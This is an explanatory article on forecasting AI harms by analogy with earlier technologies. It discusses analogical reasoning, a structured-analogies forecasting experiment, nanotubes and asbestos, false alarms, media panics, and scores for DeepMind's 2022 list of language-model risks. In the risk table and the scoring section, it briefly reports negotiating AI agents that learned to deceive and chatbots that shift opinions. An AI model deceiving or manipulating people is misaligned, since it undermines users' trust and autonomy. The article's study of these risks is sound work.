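# Predicting AI harms by analogy with earlier technologies

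## How an argument from an earlier technology works, and how to score it

Forecasting AI harms by analogy means using what an earlier technology did to people as evidence about what an AI system will do to them. The earlier technology is the *source technology*, and the AI system is the *target technology*. Most of these forecasts are warnings, such as the argument that ad-funded chatbots will harm their users as social media did. But people also use analogies to calm fears, for instance by pointing to the bank tellers who kept their jobs for years after the cash machine arrived. An analogy used to predict that a feared harm will be small or absent is a *reassuring analogy*.

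These arguments often involve two kinds of software. A *language model* is a system trained to predict text, which can be used to write, answer questions and converse. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, and training adjusts it until real text gets a high probability. The model can then produce new text by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. A *recommender system* chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicting what the user will click or watch. Recommender systems are also a form of AI, but forecasters often treat them as a source technology because they reached a mass public years before language models did.

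### Why people argue from precedent

Governments and companies have to decide how to handle a new technology before there are data on what its wide use does to people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Policymakers who act early may write useless or even harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. An analogy with an earlier technology offers indirect evidence while direct evidence is missing.

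Much of the early thinking about language models worked this way. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into two groups. An *observed risk* is a harm with evidence already in the target technology. An *anticipated risk* is one nobody has yet seen there but that seems likely enough to deserve attention. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, drew their anticipated risks from assessments of other language technologies.

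### The form of the argument

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the argument three steps: the source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature or a similar one.

One of the anticipated risks in the 2022 taxonomy fits this form well. In an earlier experiment, people who talked to a human-like chatbot disclosed more private information than people who talked to a machine-like one. Weidinger and colleagues inferred that chatbots built on language models might draw out private information in the same way, which companies or others could then exploit. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, writing in the 1960s, set arguments like this out in two columns:

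| | Source: earlier chatbots | Target: chatbots built on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Converse with the user | Converse with the user |
| Known similarity | Can seem human-like | Can seem human-like |
| Harm carried over | Users disclose more private information | Users will disclose more private information (inferred) |

Hesse called the resemblances across each row *horizontal relations*. The *vertical relations* run down a column and connect the features of one technology. Here the vertical relation is that people disclose more *because* the technology seems human.

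Counting similarities is a poor way to judge the argument, because an extra similarity doesn't always make it stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", among line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do. In a second example, which is closer to forecasting, the argument is that Mars may have life because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is colder, but this similarity weakens the argument because cold makes life less likely.

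Hesse therefore required that the vertical relations be causal, and that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. She also required observable similarities between the two, which later writers mostly regard as too strict. The causal requirement also has exceptions. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that metal points would attract both. His guess was reasonable even though he had no causal theory linking the twelve properties to attraction by points.

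### Surface similarity and shared mechanism

In AI forecasting, the causal requirement matters most. A *shared mechanism* is a causal process that produced the harm in the source and is also at work in the target. It can be present in technologies that look nothing alike. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. Recognizing those relations takes knowledge of the field. According to *The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development* (2018), novice students sort physics problems by the objects in them, putting all the blocks on slopes together, while physicists sort them by the principle needed to solve them.

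Someone comparing AI products can make the novices' mistake of judging by appearance in two ways. A chatbot that follows a script and one built on a language model look the same on a screen, but they produce their replies by different processes, so a harm that came from the script will not carry over to the language model. A video feed and a chatbot look different, but they may cause harm through the same mechanism if their developers tune both to keep people using them.

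The philosopher Paul Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, built a theory of analogical argument around this point. A good argument, on Bartha's account, has to state a clear relationship in the source that is capable of generalization. That comes to two conditions:

- *Prior association*: in the source, there is a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature carried over.
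- *Potential for generalization*: there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference stands in the way.

The connection determines which features matter. Bartha separates critical features from secondary ones, as Kenny Easwaran explains in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*. One known difference in a critical feature defeats the argument, while differences in secondary features only weaken it.

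In the chatbot example, Weidinger and colleagues cite a possible explanation for the disclosures, which is that people open up to something that seems human but that they know to be artificial, because they are less afraid of being judged. If that is right, seeming human and being known to be a machine are both critical, and the method of generating replies is secondary. A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that affects whether the harm carries over. If users of the newer chatbots believed that company staff were reading every conversation, that would be a disanalogy, because the fear of judgement would return. On this explanation, the switch from scripts to language models would not be one.

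There is no set procedure for finding the critical features. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal schema for analogical reasoning exists. Norton holds that facts about the particular case alone determine whether an analogy is sound. But people can write the features down, which at least lets critics dispute them. *RiskLens* (2026), a tool for product designers, ranks past AI incidents by their relevance to a new product using explicit technical, operational and user-facing attributes. An older tool, Farsight, instead retrieves incident reports whose text resembles the designer's prompt.

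Forecasters tend to claim more for an argument from an earlier technology than even a good one supports. Bartha holds that a good argument of this kind makes its conclusion *plausible*, meaning worth investigating, but adds no real support beyond that. Hesse thought that some analogies could raise a conclusion's probability. The disagreement matters for scoring because calling a harm worth investigating is not a forecast that it will probably happen.

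### One precedent or many

An argument from a single precedent is weak because it depends on a general rule drawn from one case. In Aristotle's example, the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians went badly, so war against neighbours is bad, so Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes. Arguments that compare AI with nuclear weapons have the same weakness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, reports the criticism that they rely on a sample of one and on a historical record that may be biased.

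A *reference class* is a set of past cases whose outcomes are counted to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. If 4 of 20 earlier consumer technologies had led to some harm (invented numbers), the starting estimate for the next one would be 20%. Unlike an analogy, which uses detailed knowledge of why one thing happened, a reference class uses only how often it happened. The estimate therefore depends on which cases are included. A broad class mixes cases that have little in common, while a narrow one may contain little more than a single precedent. Some critics think AI is too unlike anything earlier for either method to work. How well people predict with analogies can be partly tested by experiment, as Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong have done.

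### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows what an analogy can contribute. All the numbers here are invented. Let *s* be the chance that the mechanism is shared, *p1* the chance of harm if it is, and *p0* the chance of harm if it is not. Then

P(harm) = s·p1 + (1 − s)·p0

Suppose the chance of harm is p1 = 0.8 if the mechanism carries over and p0 = 0.2 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is fairly confident that it carries over, with s = 0.7, should put the overall chance of harm at 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. A sceptic with s = 0.3 gets 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. They agree about the source technology, but one thinks harm is more likely than not and the other thinks it is less likely. If p1 and p0 were equal, *s* would have no effect on the forecast, so the analogy wouldn't help however close the resemblance.

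The figure for p1 rests on the assumption that the mechanism caused the harm in the source, which is often disputed. Let *d* be the chance that it did, and suppose that if it did not, a technology sharing the mechanism has only the background risk of 0.2. With d = 0.5, p1 falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The confident forecaster's estimate then drops from 0.62 to 0.41, close to the sceptic's. So a forecaster can be right that AI resembles social media, for example, and still be overconfident because the evidence that the mechanism caused the harm there was weaker than it looked.

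Philosophers of physics have argued over a problem very similar to the question of where *s* comes from. Black holes should give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, too weak to detect, so physicists look for its counterpart in laboratory fluids that trap sound as a black hole traps light. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that success in the fluid confirms nothing about black holes, because the inference assumes that the physicists' model of the black hole is adequate, which is what is in doubt. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, are more optimistic, but only where separate theoretical arguments support an assumption common to both systems. On either view, studying the source more closely will not by itself establish that the target works the same way. Dardashti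 and colleagues also show that adding more kinds of source system brings diminishing returns. Five precedents that all rely on the same doubtful assumption provide much weaker support than five independent ones.

AI forecasters are in a better position than the physicists because they can examine the target. Nobody can measure a chatbot's social effects before its release, but its developers know what they trained it to do, and researchers can watch a few hundred people use it. Without this kind of evidence, a forecaster is guessing at *s*.

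### Five scoring questions

"Did it come true?" is too blunt a question for forecasts like these. Five narrower ones do better:

1. **Did the harm occur?** This needs evidence from the target technology itself. More evidence about the source does not count.
2. **Did it occur through the predicted mechanism?** In the chatbot example, people would have to disclose more *because* the system seems human. Disclosing more simply because they use chatbots for more tasks would be a miss.
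3. **Did it reach the predicted scale?** A handful of documented cases does not bear out a forecast about society at large.
4. **Did it come at the predicted time?** A forecast whose date lies beyond December 2026 is still open.
5. **Did it fall on the predicted people?** A harm forecast for voters may turn up among schoolchildren.

The answer to each question can be yes, partly, no, or unknown. If the forecaster did not specify a scale, a date or a group, the question about it has no answer, and this does not count in the forecaster's favour.

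The question about mechanism is the most informative about the analogy itself, because a harm can have another cause. In the sceptic's version of the worked example, 0.14 of the 0.38 probability of harm comes from cases where the mechanism is not shared, so more than a third of that forecaster's "hits" would owe nothing to the analogy. A single miss also proves little, because a harm given a 62% chance should fail to appear 38% of the time, so judging a kind of inference takes several cases.

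### Three traps in scoring

**Vague forecasts are hard to get wrong.** The weaker a conclusion, the easier it is to support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might be inhabited because they resemble Earth, and one later logician found this plausible because Reid had claimed so little. Forecasts about AI are often similarly modest. The label "anticipated" in the 2022 taxonomy specifies no probability, date or scale, and a statement that language models *could* make scams more effective comes true with the first such scam. This is not a fault in a document written to guide precautions, but it makes a yes on the first question easy to get. The most valuable forecasts are those that could have been wrong on the other four.

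**Warnings can prevent the harm they predict.** In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That warning came from tests rather than a precedent, but warnings based on precedents are hard to score for the same reason. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been small. Either way, the harm is scored as not having occurred. Judging whether the inference was bad requires looking at what happened where the precautions were missing. Models whose weights anyone can download offer one comparison, since their safeguards are easier to remove. Reassuring analogies have the reverse problem, because people who believe them may drop the precautions that were keeping the harm small.

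**Anyone can find a fitting analogy afterwards.** Suppose ten commentators each pick a different earlier technology, and each has only a 20% chance of being right by luck (invented numbers again). There is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one is right, and people will remember that commentator as prescient and forget those who were wrong. A partial defence is to count only forecasts published before the outcome was known, with their reasoning as first stated, and to look for the ones that failed. But people quote warnings that came true far more often than ones that did not, so a collection of well-documented forecasts will probably still make analogy look better than it is.

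## How well analogies have predicted outcomes outside AI

In an experiment, researchers count every forecast, which avoids the problem of remembering only the successes. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran one on conflicts such as strikes and takeover bids. The evidence on harms from technology is less systematic. It consists of single cases, such as the prediction that carbon nanotubes would injure people as asbestos does, and collections of old warnings, which people mostly compiled to make a point.

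### A test on eight real conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people left to themselves stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their view. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and considered no others. Two researchers objected that the port hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

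People also fail to use relevant precedents they know about until someone asks. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team designing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked an experienced colleague about similar projects, the colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

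Green and Armstrong's remedy, *structured analogies*, has experts supply the precedents and an administrator turn them into a forecast:

1. The administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
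4. Each expert lists similarities and differences, rates every analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In the experiment, the rule was to take the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

One expert, for example, compared a hostile bid for a telephone company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Under the rule, only the bank takeover counted.

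The eight test conflicts were real, and included a nurses' pay dispute, an artists' sit-in at a gallery, and two countries close to war over a dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts whose outcomes the experts might have known. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 28% of the time on average.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 28% |
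| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Experts with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Unaided expertise helped very little. In a companion study, 29% of undergraduates' forecasts about the same conflicts were right, according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and their low-confidence ones 41%.

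Part of the improvement came from using the rule, rather than the experts' judgment, to turn their analogies into predictions. When the experts made their own predictions after listing their analogies, they were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time.

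It is less clear why having several analogies helped, since the rule used only the closest one. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Experts who recalled several analogies may have been more likely to find a good match. Or they may have understood that kind of conflict better, although specialists with five or more years' experience did slightly worse than those with less. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random and could not control how many analogies each expert could recall.

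The size of the effect is also uncertain. Most of the overall gain came from two conflicts, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport. Without them, structured analogies scored 36% and unaided judgement 31%. Unaided judgement did better on the nurses' dispute, with 73% against 57%. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict.

Forecasting a technology's harms also differs from the task in the experiment. The experts there chose from a short list of decisions that a few identifiable people could soon make, and they did not have to predict when. Someone forecasting how chatbots will affect their users has no such list and may wait decades for the answer. So no one should expect 60% accuracy from analogies about AI. The experiment does give some support for seeking more than one precedent, writing down how the precedents differ from the case being forecast, and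 deciding in advance how they will determine the forecast.

### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders made of carbon sheets one atom thick. Multi-walled nanotubes have several nested cylinders and are typically 10 to 200 nanometres wide and up to tens of micrometres long. Nanotubes are strong and conduct electricity well, and manufacturers made more than 14,400 tons of them in 2022. Some look very much like asbestos fibres, which cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes that line the chest and abdomen. According to *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, people worried about the health of workers handling nanotubes even before commercial production began.

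Researchers already had an explanation of the harm from asbestos that did not depend on its chemistry, which made the argument stronger than resemblance alone would have. In 1972 the pathologist Mearl Stanton proposed that durable fibres cause cancer "simply because they are fibers", and by 1981 had tested 72 fibrous materials. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes two later studies that supported the idea. In the first, rats inhaled either long or short fibres of the same type of asbestos, and only the long ones caused lung tumours and mesotheliomas. The second compared the lungs of 78 people who had died of mesothelioma with those of 78 who had died of other causes, and found that the risk of mesothelioma rose with the concentration of fibres longer than 8 micrometres.

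The explanation depends on three properties of the fibre:

- **It is thin.** Thin fibres can travel deep into the lungs, and a fraction of them reach the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.
- **It is long.** The pleura clears particles through small pores. Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, suggest that long fibres cannot get through these pores and stay behind. *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells* puts the threshold at about 5 micrometres. Above about 10 micrometres, macrophages, the immune cells that swallow debris, cannot fully engulf a fibre. This "frustrated phagocytosis" draws in more immune cells, and the inflammation injures the membrane.
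- **It is durable.** A fibre that dissolved would stop causing trouble. One that lasts keeps the inflammation going, and persistent inflammation is thought to raise the risk of cancer.

Bartha would call thinness, length and durability the critical features and chemical composition a secondary one. The analogy therefore gave an unusually specific forecast that long, straight nanotubes would behave like asbestos and short or tangled ones would not.

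Two groups published tests of this in 2008. Craig Poland and colleagues in Edinburgh injected 50 micrograms of fibres into the abdomens of ordinary mice, where the lining is similar to that of the chest. The team used one sample of short nanotubes, one of tangled nanotubes and two of long ones (Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac, 2009, *Mesothelioma*). For comparison, it used long asbestos, short asbestos and carbon black, a sooty carbon powder. After a day and after a week, only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos had produced inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells around material the body can't remove. This matches the forecast, but a week is too short to see whether inflammation leads to cancer.

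To look for the cancer itself, Atsuya Takagi and colleagues in Tokyo injected 3 milligrams of MWCNT-7, a long, rigid nanotube, into the abdomens of mice. The mice had only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Mesothelioma developed in 14 of 16 mice given the nanotubes and 14 of 18 given asbestos. None developed in mice given fullerene, a form of carbon whose particles are not fibres, so the carbon itself was not the cause.

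Critics objected that the dose was too high, that these mice were prone to cancer, and that injection bypasses the lungs. The dose was 60 times the one in Poland's study. Takagi, Hirose and colleagues (2012), in *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes*, addressed the first objection by repeating the experiment with lower doses. Mesothelioma developed in 5 of 20 mice at a thousandth of the original dose, 17 of 20 at a hundredth, and 19 of 20 at a tenth. Other researchers addressed the second objection by using ordinary rats. In a 2018 study that Ahmed and colleagues review, every rat injected with one of four straight types of nanotube developed mesothelioma. Two of the 41 rats given one of three tangled types also did, but the reviewers count both cases as spontaneous.

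The objection about injection is harder to answer. Injecting a material can show that it is a *hazard*, meaning it can cause cancer, but can't measure the *risk*, which is how likely it is to cause cancer at the doses people inhale.

In 2014 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) put MWCNT-7 in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and all other carbon nanotubes in Group 3, "not classifiable". Group 3 means the evidence is inadequate, so a material in it may still be dangerous. *Comparative Gene Expression Analysis of Malignant Mesothelioma and Lung Adenocarcinomas*, from November 2025, still lists MWCNT-7 in Group 2B.

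In later lung studies, rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 developed lung tumours but no pleural mesothelioma, as *Assessment of Pristine Carbon Nanotubes Toxicity in Rodent Models* reports. Asbestos also causes lung tumours, so this result partly fits the analogy. The findings on tangled nanotubes fit it less well. Ahmed and colleagues conclude from two-year animal studies that these thin, flexible nanotubes can also cause cancer, and they want the evidence reassessed. Declaring them safe by analogy with asbestos would probably have been a mistake.

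No one yet knows whether nanotubes cause cancer in people. *Human and environmental impacts of nanoparticles* lists research linking exposure to signs of inflammation and fibrosis (scarring) in sputum and blood, but these signs are not tumours. Mesothelioma can take up to 40 years to appear after exposure to asbestos, according to *Malignant peritoneal mesotheliomas of rats induced by multiwalled carbon nanotubes*. If nanotubes cause cancer equally slowly, a worker first exposed in 2008 might not fall ill until 2048.

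On the five scoring questions, the harm has occurred in animals but is unknown in humans. The mechanism scores "partly" because it worked as predicted in the membranes of injected animals but doesn't explain the tumours from tangled nanotubes. The scale and timing of the harm, and whether it will fall on the workers who handle nanotubes, are still unknown. They may remain unknown if employers keep the dust down, since few cases would then appear.

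Although that score is incomplete, the forecast is a good example of how to use an analogy. It named a mechanism, so researchers could check for it in the target technology, and Poland's check took a week instead of 40 years.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A single well-chosen case can't show how often warnings come true. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, approached the question from the other end and looked for warnings that had led to needless regulation. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly from a handful of books and reports critical of health scares. A case counted as a confirmed false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist.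 Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list the verdict on each case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
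| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms, or less than 5%, and conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. This carries some weight as evidence about regulators' overreactions, because critics had every reason to pick their best examples, but it is much weaker evidence that warnings tend to come true.

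One reason is that the definition of a false alarm used here excludes wrong warnings that authorities didn't act on. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, and large studies found no link, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The alleged link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason. Someone scoring forecasts would count both as wrong predictions.

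If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Some of the "real" risks are disputable too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review treated many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by taking an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Cox argues that, by such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but think their main finding would still hold.

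Re-sorting these 88 warnings could not correct the selection bias. The list contains only warnings that somebody later called false, so warnings that everyone accepts as correct or has forgotten had little chance of getting onto it. We therefore can't infer the share of false alarms among all warnings from the share in this list.

The four confirmed cases are still useful for studying how analogies fail. Hansen and Tickner see few parallels between them, but at least three involved an inference from a precedent:

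- **Swine flu, 1976.** Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Experts also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people before suspending the programme over a rare neurological disease linked to the vaccine. The epidemic never came.
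- **Corn blight, 1971.** The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a repeat of the previous year's devastating crop disease. The disease did return, but did far less damage, probably because the weather was different.
- **Saccharin, 1977.** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so US regulators required a warning label. Later research indicated that it does so through a process that does not occur in humans.

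The fourth case, food irradiation, also began partly with harm seen in animals.

The mechanism by which saccharin harmed rats is absent in people. The nanotube forecast also depends on an inference from rats to people, so it could still fail in the same way. That inference has better support, though, because asbestos causes mesothelioma in both species, and the study of human lungs found the same effect of fibre length. Nobody had comparable human evidence for saccharin.

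### Repeating panics over radio, television and games

People who doubt warnings about AI often point to a different set of precedents, the new media that alarmed earlier generations of parents. The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with the example of radio. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared them with alcoholics. Orben notes that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

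The next worry was comic books, which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed in 1954 for children's maladjustment. His work helped bring in laws restricting them, but violence among adolescents remained a problem. Then a US task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Researchers later split into rival camps over video games, and then over smartphones and social media.

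Orben describes a four-stage cycle, which she calls Sisyphean after the man in Greek myth condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever. First, a new technology spreads among the young, and people connect it with some change in society that already worries them. Politicians, who have little to lose by it, then take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start from scratch, asking first whether the technology harms all children and only later which content affects which children. Before they have an answer, a newer technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

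The mistaken panic about radio doesn't show that fears about the latest technology are also mistaken, though the journalist Jason Feifer (2018) comes close to arguing that it does. Feifer and a collaborator read old warnings about dozens of innovations for a podcast called *Pessimists Archive*, and concluded that the impact "is almost never as bad as predicted". But they chose innovations "now taken for granted", so their collection leaves out technologies that people abandoned because the warnings were right, such as asbestos insulation.

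Orben's history does not support the inference either. Orben writes that evidence did not end the concern in any of these cases, and that public attention moved on instead. A worry that people dropped before anyone resolved it counts as unknown on the first scoring question. The episodes also have little in common beyond the public's reaction, and technologies that provoke similar alarm, such as radio and a chatbot, can affect a child through quite different mechanisms and with quite different results.

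The history does show that alarm alone is poor evidence of danger. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how personal experience affects which technologies people see as corrupting the young. They take no position on whether any of those technologies does harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of new media are seriously harmful, and that 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the rest cause a panic. A medium that causes a panic then still has a 20% chance of being seriously harmful. A sceptic who cuts the estimate to 2% because of the alarm is as mistaken as a worried parent who raises it to 80%.

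Orben concludes that researchers make too little use of precedent. They treat each technology as new even though it has more in common with its predecessors than not, so they learn little from one that would help with the next. Orben sees research on what a technology allows its users to do as a promising alternative, because findings about an activity can carry over to any other technology that allows it. This approach is close to basing analogies on a shared mechanism.

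### Warnings that came true and stopped looking like harms

Some defenders of the old pessimists argue that the predicted changes often did happen, but that people who grew up afterwards had different values and saw nothing wrong with them. Socrates, for example, complained that writing would make learners forgetful. People who can look things up do have less reason to memorize them, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get better at memorizing.

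Figures in Orben's article suggest that something similar happened with children's media. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America complained of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". American children at the time spent about 10 hours a week on all media combined. Fifty years later they spent more than 14 hours a week on television alone, and by 2019 British children were spending over 20 hours a week online. The surveys differ in country and method, so they don't form a single trend line. Still, anyone who warned in the 1930s that electronic media would take over more and more of childhood was broadly correct, even though later parents got used to each stage and worried about the next.

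This is a fair objection to anyone who treats people's lack of concern today as proof that a warning failed. People's later approval may even be one of the effects the critics feared. But the objection applies only to some warnings. If we could defend every warning that seems to have failed by saying that people stopped minding, no warning could ever fail. Preston's claims about addiction, nerves and sleep, and Wertham's about delinquency, were about causes and effects, so a change in values can't make them true or false.

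When scoring a warning, it helps to ask separately whether the predicted change happened and whether it was bad by the standards of the person who gave the warning. For Socrates' forecast, the answer to both is probably yes. A reader can disagree with Socrates about the value of memory and still accept that the forecast was correct.

### No systematic record of technology warnings

No systematic dataset of past warnings and their outcomes appears to exist, which makes all of this harder to judge. The list of 88 covers only alleged false alarms in health and the environment, and *Pessimists Archive* collects warnings about things that people now accept. Green and Armstrong mention a better resource for studying war, a database of conflicts since the Second World War that the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield built to help analysts find suitable analogies.

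A useful dataset would need to include forgotten warnings as well as famous ones. For each warning, it would record the proposed mechanism, the evidence offered at the time, and whether the people building the technology shared the concern. A panel would then judge the outcomes, preferably without knowing who had made each forecast, and many verdicts would be as disputable as those on the 88. Without such a record, nobody knows what share of warnings about new technologies came true, so estimates for AI have no sound base rate to start from.

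## DeepMind's 2022 list of harms expected from language models

Nobody can calculate a success rate for technology warnings in general, but it is possible to score one complete list of forecasts. Weidinger and colleagues published a suitable list, a taxonomy of risks from language models, in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. It includes forecasts that nobody now quotes as well as the famous ones.

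### How the researchers made the list

Weidinger and colleagues began work in autumn 2020 with workshops at DeepMind, where researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee problems. They then checked for problems they had missed by reading research in machine-learning safety, gender studies, philosophy and political science, as well as policy papers and news articles. They published a long report in December 2021 and a shorter paper in June 2022.

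The 2021 report says of each anticipated risk that "further analysis is needed to establish the likelihood and circumstances" in which it would be a serious concern.

The researchers covered only harms from running text-based models. They excluded harms from training the models, such as poor conditions for the workers who label data. They also excluded multimodal systems, which combine text with images or robotics, and specific applications such as chatbots for psychotherapy, but they included general-purpose conversational agents. The 2021 report also excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away. Harms outside these limits do not count as ones the researchers failed to predict.

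### The ten anticipated risks and their precedents

| Anticipated risk | Precedent or other evidence cited in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Inferring private traits from text | Programs that analyse tweets to predict politics, age and relapse into addiction |
| Help with cyberattacks | A coding assistant whose developers warned about malware; fake security reports |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | None |
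| Surveillance and censorship | Machine-learning tools taking over the work of millions of human analysts |
| Over-reliance on human-like systems | Robots and other interactive systems, which people credit with more abilities when they seem human |
| Disclosure of private information | An experiment with human-like chatbots; customer-service chatbots |
| Nudging, deception and manipulation | Two AI agents that learned to deceive while negotiating |
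| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Industrial robots in factories and warehouses |
| Damage to creative work | "Patent-busting"; early language models that imitated authors |
| Unequal access to the benefits | Almost any breakthrough technology |

The evidence on tweets, chatbots and negotiating agents comes from other language technologies, but the evidence on robots and patents does not. The coding assistant was itself built on a language model, so that evidence comes from the technology the list is about.

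### Scores for six of the forecasts

Six of the ten forecasts get a full score here. The table leaves out scale and time because none of the six gives a figure or a date. The paper comes closest to setting a deadline when it excludes capabilities several years away, which implies that the listed harms needed no great technical advance.

| Anticipated risk | Did it occur? | Through the predicted mechanism? | To the predicted people? |
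|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring private traits | Partly | Yes, in experiments | Partly |
| Surveillance and censorship | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Partly | Not specified |
| Fraud and scams | Yes | Partly | Not specified |
| Damage to creative work | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unequal access | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The other four get a line each:

- **Over-reliance:** it occurred, though seeming human is only one of the reasons people trust chatbots too much.
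- **Disclosure:** people do confide in chatbots, but it is unclear how much of this is because they seem human.
- **Manipulation:** chatbots can shift opinions in experiments, while harm to ordinary users is harder to document.
- **Jobs:** office hiring has weakened in the United States, and how far AI is responsible is in dispute.

### Private traits and surveillance

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to improve the accuracy of guesses about people's sexuality, religion and other traits, which would help others build detailed profiles of them without their consent. They added that a wrong guess can also do harm if someone acts on it.

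*Beyond Memorization* (Robin Staab and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by asking language models to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. The best model was right on its first guess 85% of the time and worked about 240 times faster than a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Simon Lermen and colleagues, 2026) went further and matched pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person. When the method was set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

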